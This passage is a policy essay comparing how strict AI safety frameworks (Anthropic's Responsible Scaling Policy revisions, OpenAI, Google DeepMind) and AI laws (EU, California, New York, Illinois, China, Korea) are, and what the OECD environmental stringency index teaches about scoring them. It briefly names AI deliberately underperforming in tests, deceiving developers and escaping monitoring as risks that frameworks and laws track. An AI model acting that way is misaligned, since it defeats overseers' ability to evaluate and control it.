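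The forum critics use something like the legal-force sense of "strict", while Karnofsky is mostly arguing about protection. He could accept that version 3.0 is less strict in the critics' sense and still think it will prevent more harm. Agreeing on a set of weights seems unlikely to settle much between them, because they would still disagree about what a voluntary policy can make a company do.

Karnofsky hoped that ambitious but achievable goals would get more done than distant requirements, and the months since offer some evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed a goal due in January 2027, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. By April, Anthropic had also launched its planned "moonshot" research projects on security. However, launching a project is much easier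 than keeping out state attackers, so meeting these goals does not yet show that they achieve as much as the old requirements would have. Anthropic can also add to the Roadmap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October edition added a plan for a policy on the pace of AI development.

In November, Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models. That month, its chief executive still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing it down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause helps Karnofsky's case because it shows that the company can hold back models without having promised to. But it covers release, not development, and Anthropic can end it without breaking its policy, which is what worried the critics.

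### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since the rewrite, and these amendments also both tightened and loosened it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since 8 July, logs them. A list that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still gave 3.4 as the latest version.

Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This did not change what Anthropic was permitted to do, because no earlier version forbade pausing. Version 3.1 also clarified the AI-research threshold. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities. This is harder to reach, since twice the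 research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic regarded both changes as clarifications, but a critic who had read the original threshold as referring to productivity could regard the second as a loosening.

Version 3.2, which followed later in April, only tightened the policy. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic had previously chosen after consulting the Trust and the board. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly.

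Version 3.3, in May, made a single threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In version 3.0, the new threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The revised threshold also covers less destructive weapons, because the consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is a higher bar than significant help. A model that helps a lot with an extraordinarily destructive weapon, but can't replace a specialist, could therefore meet the old threshold and not the new one. If a model can replace a specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, it could meet the new threshold and not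 the old one. Ranking policies on "thresholds" as a single dimension, from lower to higher, hides these opposing changes.

Version 3.4 made five changes. One is stricter: Anthropic must now disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report, which its previous report had already done. Anthropic no longer has to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It must show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. A Risk Report may now describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and several outside reviewers may divide a report between them.

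The remaining change is also to the AI-research threshold. Anthropic now considers a model past it if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Progress that stayed constant but would have been much slower without AI would not count. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it thinks steady progress is less likely to signal. But heavy automation of research could then go on for some time without triggering the safeguards, if other causes of progress weakened at the same rate.

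### Similar revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework was also mixed. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research, where no thresholds apply. But it began to require reports on whether its safeguards were adequate and added several kinds of misaligned behaviour to the research list, including deliberate underperformance in tests.

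The revision also introduced an escape clause. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's old footnote set no such minimum, so OpenAI's clause permits less than the footnote did once a company invokes it.

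Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It added recommended security levels for each threshold, a fuller procedure for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, and a first approach to models that deceive their developers. It also said that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The revised framework was therefore more demanding on paper but also more conditional as a whole. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own rewrite a year later. Stelling and colleagues' worry that standards could slip across the industry applies to all three companies, since each has at some point linked its safeguards to what the others do.

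## AI laws compared provision by provision

Laws ought to be easier to rank than company frameworks. Legislatures often copy one another's definitions, while no two companies word their promises alike. Statutes also change more slowly than frameworks, which a company can rewrite whenever its board agrees. Four sets of rules make a fair test because they all bind the developers of the most capable models: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

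The table below draws its entries for the American laws from the statutes: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) (an archive's copy of the enacted text), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the EU column, the entries on frameworks, incident deadlines and outside evaluation come from the Code, which companies can decline to sign. The AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

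| Provision | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Models above 10^25 operations (presumed to pose systemic risk); no revenue test | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Framework | Sent to the AI Office; summary published only where needed | Published | Published, and must describe practices "in detail" | Published, from 2028 |
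| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | None | None | Independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law; confidential reporting tool | No retaliation; anonymous channel; special rules in court | Nothing in the Act | No retaliation; anonymous channel |
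| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | Same as New York |
| Regulator's powers | Demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict or recall a model | Receive reports; attorney general can sue | As California, and can write further rules | As California |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, except as marked |

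In all three states, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but the stated fines for failing to report apply only to developers above that revenue threshold.

### Three states with one template

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as built on the same core template. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also share a definition of the incidents that developers must report, so New York's shorter reporting deadline can be compared directly with California's. A developer that reports an incident after two days satisfies both states, but one that reports after ten days satisfies only California,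 so New York is stricter on this provision in the permission sense. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York also penalizes repeated violations more heavily. A developer that commits ten violations could owe up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. Large developers in New York must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

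California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers more strongly than New York's RAISE Act, which has no whistleblower section. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In court, the employee need only show that reporting was probably one factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way regardless. Judges can award legal fees to an employee who wins and can restrain the developer while the case continues. New York's general labour law may protect some of the same people, so the two states may differ less than the two acts do.

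Neither law dominates the other. If whistleblower protection is left out on the grounds that it is employment law, New York is at least as strict as California on almost every provision once both laws are in force. One exception is that, unlike California, New York exempts academic research at its universities. Few universities are likely to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, but the exemption still matters here because a dominant law must be at least as strict on every provision, however minor.

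Illinois was the first state to mandate independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must each year hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and give that auditor the unredacted versions of what it publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

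Illinois is stricter than California on audits, incident deadlines and repeat penalties. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's but omits the rules on legal fees, burden of proof and court orders, although the Illinois law also extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover breaches of the AI law. California is therefore still stricter on whistleblower protection, so neither law ranks above the other overall.

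The Illinois and New York laws come closest to a clear ranking. From 2028, Illinois will match New York on coverage, incident deadlines and fines, and will be stricter on audits and whistleblowers. New York will still have its rule-writing power and its requirement that frameworks describe practices in detail. The rule-writing power adds no duties for developers until the regulator uses it, so a reader who counts only current duties could reasonably call Illinois stricter overall from 2028.

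A clause in the Illinois law complicates this comparison. Illinois, like California and New York, lets developers comply with a federal rule instead if its requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal rule can replace only the state's incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it can replace compliance with the Act more generally. To qualify in Illinois, the federal rule must be at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting and, separately, on audits, so a strong audit requirement can't make up for weak reporting. The test does not mention whistleblowers, so a federal rule could pass it without protecting them, and how much of the state's own protection still applied would then be open to dispute.

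### The EU against the states

The EU's law is stricter than each of the three state laws on coverage, penalties and powers. Its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs, and it has no revenue test. Its maximum fine rises with turnover, so a developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million. California would have to prove 300 violations to fine it as much. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on EU enforcement, lists powers to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market. None of the three state laws lets its regulator recall a model.

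The states require more public disclosure than the Code does. A large developer in California must publish its framework, subject to redactions, and must publish a reason for any material change within 30 days of making it. The Code asks signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, and to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. So none of the six pairs in the table has one member that is stricter on every row.

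Some of the rows also compare different things under one name. The Code's outside evaluators test what a model can do, while Illinois's auditors check whether a company has followed the law. The incident deadlines are even harder to compare. Under the Code, developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harms, including harms to fundamental rights or the environment, within 15. New York's 72-hour deadline is within that range but applies to different events. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable in New York before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A serious violation of fundamental rights is not reportable there unless it also meets the state's definition of an incident.

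*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by other researchers that found the same difficulty between the EU and California. SB 53 attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither category has a direct counterpart in the EU rules. A deadline of 72 hours is not simply a stricter version of a deadline of 2 to 15 days when the two cover different events.

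### Laws that regulate different things

The row headings used to compare EU and American state laws don't fit laws elsewhere. China had no single AI law by August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, but it has binding rules on particular services. Measures from 2022 and 2023 impose duties on providers of synthetic media and generative AI, covering training data, security assessments, user protection and content. Since September 2025, specified synthetic content has needed a visible label and a hidden marker. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added AI provisions in January 2026.

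South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which is used in specified consequential fields, and "high-performance" AI, which has a computing threshold. It also requires transparency about some generated content and makes certain foreign providers appoint a representative in the country. Only the high-performance category resembles the American laws. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no fines for companies.

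The choice of dimensions can largely determine whether China or California ranks as stricter. A list taken from California's SB 53 would include published frameworks, reports on the internal use of models, and protection for safety staff, and China's labelling rules would score nothing on it. SB 53 would score almost nothing if the list came from the Chinese rules, which cover labels, training data and content controls.

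Laws that cover the same dimensions are easier to compare, even when each is stricter on some of them. New York's and California's laws differ on incident deadlines and whistleblower provisions, but a critic of either law would accept that both dimensions belong in the comparison and could argue about their relative importance. When a dimension is missing from one law, people have to agree on whether to include it before they can weight it, and neither statute helps them decide.

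In the permission sense, a law that doesn't cover a dimension has the lowest possible level of stringency on it. SB 53 permits unlabelled images, and the Chinese labelling rules permit a company to have no catastrophic-risk framework. Neither permits everything the other does, so the two are unranked, like any other pair in which each law is stricter on a different dimension.

The objection is weaker for protection. A missing clause may mean that a government has not addressed a danger, that it relies on a different tool, or that the danger arises somewhere else. A country without a company that trains frontier models may see little point in rules for training them. It could still reduce risk by controlling how hospitals, banks and public agencies use models built abroad. A score of zero for "duties on model developers" would accurately describe its laws but would be a poor measure of how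 well it protects people.

Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, covering four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. Most duties fell on other parties, such as platforms, purchasers and firms that existing regulators already supervised. Prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Two countries can therefore both have "incident reporting" provisions that bind different parties, such as the company that built the model in one country and a bank that uses it in the other.

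Laws with different provisions can be compared on one scale under a broader heading such as "transparency", which covers both a Chinese label on a synthetic image and a Californian safety framework. But the label helps viewers recognise a fake, while the framework helps outsiders judge how a company handles catastrophic risk. A government could therefore score well on transparency without requiring anything relevant to the risk of biological weapons.

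### One law or a country's whole set

A provision missing from a country's main AI statute may be in another of its laws. Korea's rules on automated decisions about individuals, for example, are in its Personal Information Protection Act, so a comparison based on the AI Basic Act alone would miss them. China has no main AI statute, so a comparison limited to such statutes would leave it out.

Prabhakar and colleagues therefore compare portfolios, which are dated lists of a government's official instruments, including laws, regulations, strategies, guidance, institutional mandates and budgets. The evaluator first states the level of government, the cutoff date, the types of instrument to include and how to handle translation. The evaluator then lists every instrument with its date and legal status before scoring any of them, and each score must cite the provision behind it. Fixing the inventory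 in advance prevents an evaluator from adding a helpful document after a favoured country has scored badly.

The method also distinguishes an absent rule from missing evidence. The evaluator gives a score of 1 on the five-point scale only if a search supports the conclusion that no provision exists. If the evaluator can't tell, perhaps because a document has no reliable translation, the item is "not scorable". The evaluator leaves it out, spreads its weight over the remaining items, and reports what share of the items received a score. If a whole category is not scorable, the evaluator gives no overall score.

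This makes a considerable difference to the scores. Suppose two of three equally weighted items score 4 and evidence for the third is missing. The average is 4 if the third item is not scorable and 3 if the evaluator treats it as absent. The "not scorable" rule avoids penalising a government for publishing in a language the evaluator can't read. It can also benefit a government that publishes little, because a real gap doesn't lower its score if nobody can confirm it. Reporting the share of scored items shows how much is missing, but not whether the missing items would have raised or lowered the result. Prabhakar and colleagues have yet to apply the full method to a complete portfolio, so it is unclear how often the choice between the two treatments would change a ranking.

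Schwab and colleagues also record when they have confirmed that a provision is absent. They score individual provisions instead of whole portfolios, which makes it easier to see who has to do what but doesn't settle how the provisions add up.

For the United States, the decision whether to include state law matters more than any single score. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude state law unless the evaluator declares a wider scope, so by default the American portfolio contains executive orders, the existing powers of federal agencies and voluntary technical standards, but none of the three state laws in the table. The EU would then look far stricter than the United States on frontier models, even though large developers covered by SB 53 already have to publish frameworks and report incidents.

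A ranking that includes state laws has to settle how to combine them. Each of the three laws adds to a developer's other legal duties without replacing them, so a company subject to all three has to meet the strictest version of each requirement: the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, Illinois's audits from 2028, and California's whistleblower rules for the staff they cover. This combined set is at least as strict as each law on every requirement and stricter on some. It would be a sensible way to measure what a company like OpenAI or Google faces nationally, but it would misrepresent what Illinois chose to require.

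### Why a ranking needs a date

The EU's amendment to its AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. But the amendment tightened the Act too, raising the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, and it rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The two new bans, on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, began on 2 December 2026.

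The European Parliament and EU ministers formally adopted a delay to the EU's high-risk duties in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, but the text in force in early July still gave 2 August as their start date. Under the amended text, those duties were more than a year away, while Korea's rules for high-impact AI had been in force since January. The EU's rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August, which made the EU stricter for frontier developers in terms of legal force. The claim that "the EU weakened its AI law in 2026" is therefore true of the high-risk duties but not of the rules for general-purpose models.

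The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, which lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. An article from before the amendment that puts New York's penalties far above California's may have been right when it was published.

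Enforcement takes longer to change than the text of a law. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are early steps, so comparing enforcement now would mostly measure how recently each regulator had started.

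Anyone comparing the laws must also decide whether to count those that have been adopted but are not yet in force. Prabhakar and colleagues count them, so Illinois's audits would already count in a portfolio that included state law. On 5 December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force. If only current duties count, it dominates New York's and Illinois's, because neither yet requires anything of developers. When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it and California's can no longer be ranked against each other, although neither text has changed. Illinois's first duties begin the same day, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, and until then there is no good case that its law is stricter than New York's.

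## How the OECD built an index of environmental policy stringency

A government that wants less pollution can tax it, limit it or subsidise the alternatives, and most do some of each. Economists who wanted to know whether strict environmental policy harms growth therefore had to compare different kinds of policy, as does anyone comparing the AI laws of China and California. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, built a composite index, a single score that combines scores on several dimensions. Botta and Koźluk introduced the index in *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (2014), and Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues rebuilt it in *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries* (2022).

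*How stringent are environmental policies?* (OECD, 2016) defines stringency as "the explicit or implicit cost of environmentally harmful behaviour". A carbon tax sets an explicit cost, while an emission limit sets an implicit one because a power company has to buy filters or burn less coal. This definition is close to the burden sense of "stricter", but it counts only the cost of polluting, not all costs to firms. A subsidy for wind power therefore makes policy more stringent, although it forbids nothing and companies gain from it. A company that keeps burning coal gives up the subsidy, and economists treat that loss as a cost.

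### From a tax rate to a score

The 2022 version covers 13 policy instruments in 40 countries, 34 of them OECD members, for every year from 1990 to 2020. Each instrument has its own unit. A carbon tax is measured in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, while a limit on nitrogen oxides is measured in milligrams per cubic metre of emissions from a large new coal-fired power plant.

Kruse and colleagues convert each of these figures into a score from 0 to 6, where 0 means the country has no such policy. They find the 10th and 90th percentiles across all countries and years in which the policy existed, which cut off the laxest and strictest tenths. Anything stricter than the 90th percentile scores 6. They divide the range between the two percentiles into five equal steps, which set the boundaries between the other scores.

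Renewable energy certificate schemes, for example, require electricity companies to get a set share of their power from green sources. The 10th percentile of the required share is 2% and the 90th is 17%, so each step is three percentage points. A share of up to 5% scores 1, between 5% and 8% scores 2, and anything above 17% scores 6.

For four instruments with a few extreme values, the index uses the 25th and 75th percentiles instead of the 10th and 90th. This has a large effect on the scores for taxes on nitrogen oxides. Any tax above $278 per tonne scores 6, although a tenth of the taxes in the data exceed $4,755. A tax of $300 therefore gets the same score as one of $4,755, even though taxes of $90 and $91 get different scores.

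About 15% of the data was missing, even after the OECD wrote to ministries to fill gaps. Kruse and colleagues used rules to estimate the missing values. If a country's records on an emission limit began in 1998, they assumed that it had no limit before then. If a figure for research spending was missing at the end of a series, they extended the trend of the previous ten years. Prabhakar and colleagues' method for AI laws would leave such items out of the score.

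### One country in one year

The country in this table is invented, but the scores follow the published thresholds.

| Group | Instrument | Level in 2020 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Nitrogen oxides from coal plants | 200 mg/m³ | 5 |
| Limits | Sulphur oxides from coal plants | 200 mg/m³ | 5 |
| Limits | Particulates from coal plants | 20 mg/m³ | 6 |
| Limits | Sulphur in diesel | 10 parts per million | 6 |
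| Prices | Carbon dioxide permits | $28 per tonne | 3 |
| Prices | Renewable energy certificates | None | 0 |
| Prices | Carbon dioxide tax | $35 per tonne | 4 |
| Prices | Nitrogen oxides tax | $150 per tonne | 3 |
| Prices | Sulphur oxides tax | None | 0 |
| Prices | Diesel tax | 55% of the pre-tax price | 5 |
| Technology support | Public research on low-carbon energy | 0.03% of GDP | 3 |
| Technology support | Guaranteed price for solar power | Equal to its global average cost | 3 |
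| Technology support | Guaranteed price for wind power | Equal to its global average cost | 2 |

The four limits average 5.5 and the six prices average 2.5. In technology support, research scores 3, and solar and wind average 2.5. Research counts as much as solar and wind together, so the group scores 2.75. The country's final score is the average of the three groups, (5.5 + 2.5 + 2.75) / 3, or 3.58. For OECD members in 2020, the real group averages were 5.07 for limits, 1.87 for prices and 2.32 for technology support, which gives an overall average of 3.09.

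Because the groups have equal weights, an instrument in a larger group counts for less. Research spending has a sixth of the total weight, while the carbon tax, as one of six prices, has an eighteenth. If the invented country abolished its carbon tax, its score would fall by 0.22 points. If it also doubled its research spending to 0.06% of GDP, its score would rise by 0.33, to 3.69. It would then count as stricter than before, even though it had abolished its carbon tax and spent an extra 0.03% of GDP on research.

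### What changed between the versions

The first version had 15 instruments and covered about 25 OECD countries up to 2012. It had only two main groups, which the OECD called market-based and non-market-based, and technology support was split between them. These are the shares of the total score that each type of instrument had in the two versions:

| Type of instrument | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
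| Emission limits and diesel standard | 25% | 33% |
| Public research spending | 25% | 17% |
| Price support for wind and solar | 12.5% | 17% |
| Taxes on pollution and diesel | 12.5% | 22% |
| Tradable permits and certificates | 12.5% | 11% |
| Deposit and refund schemes | 12.5% | Dropped |

In the first version, a deposit and refund scheme counted four times as much as a carbon tax, which shared a 12.5% weight with three other taxes. Kruse and colleagues dropped these schemes because they doubted the quality of the data, which only recorded whether a country had one. They also dropped energy efficiency certificates, which few countries used. The measure of research spending now covers nuclear power, hydrogen and carbon capture as well as renewable energy.

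It is hard to say whether these changes moved countries up or down. Kruse and colleagues compare the two versions only by their OECD averages, which are close but cover different sets of countries, and individual countries can change places without changing the average. The first version ranked the Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and Austria as the strictest in 2012. The new version's top four for 2020 are France, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Finland. France may have risen partly because the index now counts nuclear research, but it also adopted stricter policies between those years, and the earlier ranking didn't include Luxembourg.

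The change of structure affects the trend. Between 2010 and 2020, the OECD average rose by 11% with technology support included and by about 20% with only the other two groups counted. Someone who does not regard subsidies as stringency would therefore conclude that governments tightened their policies almost twice as fast.

### The authors' checks

No independent record of true stringency exists, so the OECD compared the index's scores with other measures that ought to be related. *Do Environmental Policies Matter for Productivity Growth?* (Albrizio, Botta and colleagues, 2014) reports the main results for the first version of the index. A correlation of 1 means that two measures move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

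| Compared with | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' views of how strict policy is | 0.44 | Albrizio and colleagues |
| An index of climate laws by a development bank | 0.54 | Albrizio and colleagues |
| GDP per person | 0.40 | Albrizio and colleagues |
| World Economic Forum sustainability index, 2019 | 0.58 | Kruse and colleagues |
| Yale index of environmental performance, 2020 | 0.54 | Kruse and colleagues |
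| Carbon dioxide emissions relative to GDP | -0.32 | Kruse and colleagues |
| People's exposure to fine particles | -0.12 | Kruse and colleagues |
| Carbon footprint of what residents consume | 0.34 | Kruse and colleagues |
| Administrative burdens and barriers to competition, 2018 | 0.22 | Kruse and colleagues |

Most of these correlations have the expected sign, but they are weak evidence that the index measures stringency. The index correlates only slightly better with business executives' views than with national income, so a crude measure of wealth might have done about as well on the same test. The comparison with executives also pools data from several years, which can make two measures that both rise over time look more closely related than they would in any single year.

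Countries with stricter policies have larger carbon footprints, which seems to be the opposite of what one would expect. Kruse and colleagues suggest that these countries may import goods whose production pollutes elsewhere. If so, the index could still be measuring policy correctly, but the result shows how poorly outcomes can track rules. The index's low correlation with burdens supports treating burden and strictness as distinct, since a government can make pollution expensive without slow permits or rules that favour established firms.

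Albrizio and colleagues also tested the weights by recalculating the 2012 ranking many times with random weights and plotting the range that contained 90% of each country's scores. They describe the index as relatively stable. Their chart separates countries clearly above the OECD average, countries clearly below it, and those in between. This is good evidence for sorting countries into these three groups, but weaker evidence that one country is stricter than another with an adjacent rank. Because the test varies only the weights, the effect of changing the thresholds or the list of instruments remains unknown. Kruse and colleagues published the score for every instrument, so readers can apply their own weights.

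Outside researchers have found less agreement between measures. *Measuring environmental policy stringency* (Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini, 2020) compared 13 indicators, including the OECD index and its two halves, for 19 OECD countries from 1995 to 2009. The indicators did not always rank countries alike, and those that measured spending and other efforts to reduce pollution differed most from the rest. Composite indices and measures of emissions agreed better with each other.

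### Criticisms and replies

Because the thresholds come from the data, a score of 6 means that a policy is among the strictest in the sample, which may still be too weak to solve the problem. A carbon tax of $51 per tonne currently scores 6. If a future edition added many taxes above $100 and recalculated the thresholds, the same tax would score lower. Albrizio and colleagues accept that adding countries or years may require such a recalculation, but they argue that the spread of existing policies has to serve as the yardstick because there is no straightforward way to compare the stringency of rules on different pollutants directly. This is reasonable for comparing countries within one edition, but it means that scores from the 2014 and 2022 editions should not be compared.

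Because the index counts subsidies as strictness, a country's score can fall when its subsidies become more efficient. Many governments used to guarantee wind and solar companies a fixed price, and some have since switched to auctions, which the lowest bidder wins. An auction can get the same wind farm built for less public money, but the index uses the price the government pays, so a lower price counts as less strict policy. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall in technology support after 2011 may reflect this move to more efficient policies. They divide the guaranteed price by the global cost of the technology, which corrects for cheaper turbines and panels but not for savings from the auctions themselves. They also suggest leaving technology support out for some research purposes.

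The index also uses a few energy, transport and air-pollution policies to represent all environmental policy. It leaves out water, waste, biodiversity and farm emissions, which matter a lot in countries such as New Zealand and Brazil. The OECD assumes that governments that are strict about major air pollutants are probably strict about the environment in general. Albrizio and colleagues concede that they can't test this directly. They also point out that a country relying entirely on voluntary agreements would score zero, however demanding the agreements were. This is a concern for Japan, where such agreements are common.

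Even within air pollution, the price scores ignore scope. A carbon tax of $40 scores 4 whether it covers every factory or exempts most of them. Another weakness is that permit prices depend on demand as well as on the rules. The price of European carbon permits dropped to zero in 2007, when it turned out that governments had issued more than companies needed. A recession can also lower the price, and with it a country's score, without any change in the law.

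Finally, the index measures laws as written. *Measuring Environmental Action and Economic Performance in Developing Countries* (Scrieciu, 2015) warns that policies in poorer countries may look good on paper but face serious obstacles in practice, and recommends collecting data on enforcement as well as on the rules. The OECD paper acknowledges this gap and says it matters most where institutions are weak or much of the economy is unofficial. The comparison with executives' opinions partly addresses the problem, since managers notice whether inspectors turn up, but a correlation of 0.44 is low enough that many of the laws could still go unenforced.

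The OECD has not extended the index since 2022. The data on its current web page, also titled *How stringent are environmental policies?*, still end in 2020. Much of its newer work uses a larger database, which Nachtigall, Lutz and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework*. According to the OECD's *The CAPMF* (2025), the database has 130 policy variables for 50 countries from 1990 to 2023. This partly answers the complaint about narrow coverage, but only for climate policy. In 2023, however, the OECD noted that the database did not account for the Inflation Reduction Act, a very large American package of clean-energy subsidies.

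The newer database also lets researchers compare countries without ranking them. *Identifying and tracking climate change mitigation strategies* (2023) uses it to sort countries into four types of strategy, based on how varied and how stringent their policies are. This shows differences between governments' approaches that a single score would hide.

### Which AI rules have units

In *Measuring environmental regulatory stringency*, Brunel and Levinson list multidimensionality as one of four obstacles to measuring stringency. The OECD could get around it partly because so many of the policy instruments in its index have natural units. Experts don't have to judge whether $40 per tonne is more than $30, or by how much. Such instruments start on a cardinal scale, although the scoring then discards some of the detail.

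Some provisions of AI laws have units too, but each unit omits something important.

| Provision | Unit | What the unit omits |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Hours | Which incidents a developer must report |
| Threshold for coverage | Computing operations | How dangerous a model of that size is |
| Maximum fine | Dollars, or share of turnover | How likely a fine is |
| Audits | Number per year | What the auditor has to check |

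An index could score these provisions much as the OECD scores taxes. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would score as stricter than California's 15-day one, just as a $40 carbon tax scores as stricter than a $30 one even if the two taxes cover different factories. Fines would need an extra step, because the EU's maximum is 3% of turnover and so the amount depends on the company.

The OECD's way of setting thresholds would be harder to copy. It had 1,240 country-year combinations, enough to find percentiles for most instruments. The EU, California, New York and Illinois provide only four sets of rules, and two of those have the same deadline for reporting incidents. With so few cases, whoever designs the index has to decide how much stricter a 72-hour deadline is than a 15-day one.

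Even amounts measured in the same unit can be added up in different ways. A tonne of carbon monoxide, for example, does a different amount of harm from a tonne of sulphur dioxide. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) describes an early pollution index that multiplied each pollutant's weight by a factor for its severity. Carbon monoxide then fell to the bottom of the list, with just over 2% of the total. But the severity factors differed between studies, so the result depended on which study's factors were used. An index that added reporting hours to audits would have the same problem, and its components wouldn't even share a unit.

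Many of the provisions that matter most to AI safety have no unit of measurement. They include the quality of a company's safeguards, the strength of whistleblower protection, and whether a framework describes its practices "in detail". OpenAI's threshold for biological risk depends on the word "meaningful". Anthropic's threshold of doubling the rate of AI progress was numerical, but it was not entirely clear what had to double.

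Where laws share no unit of measurement, some other indices use points chosen by their creators. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of laws on misinformation, gives a power to order corrections 1 point, removal of content 2, fines 3 and imprisonment 5. The order is plausible, but the laws provide no basis for treating imprisonment as five times as strict as a correction order. Counting every power equally produced the same overall regional pattern, though individual countries' scores can still depend on the weights.

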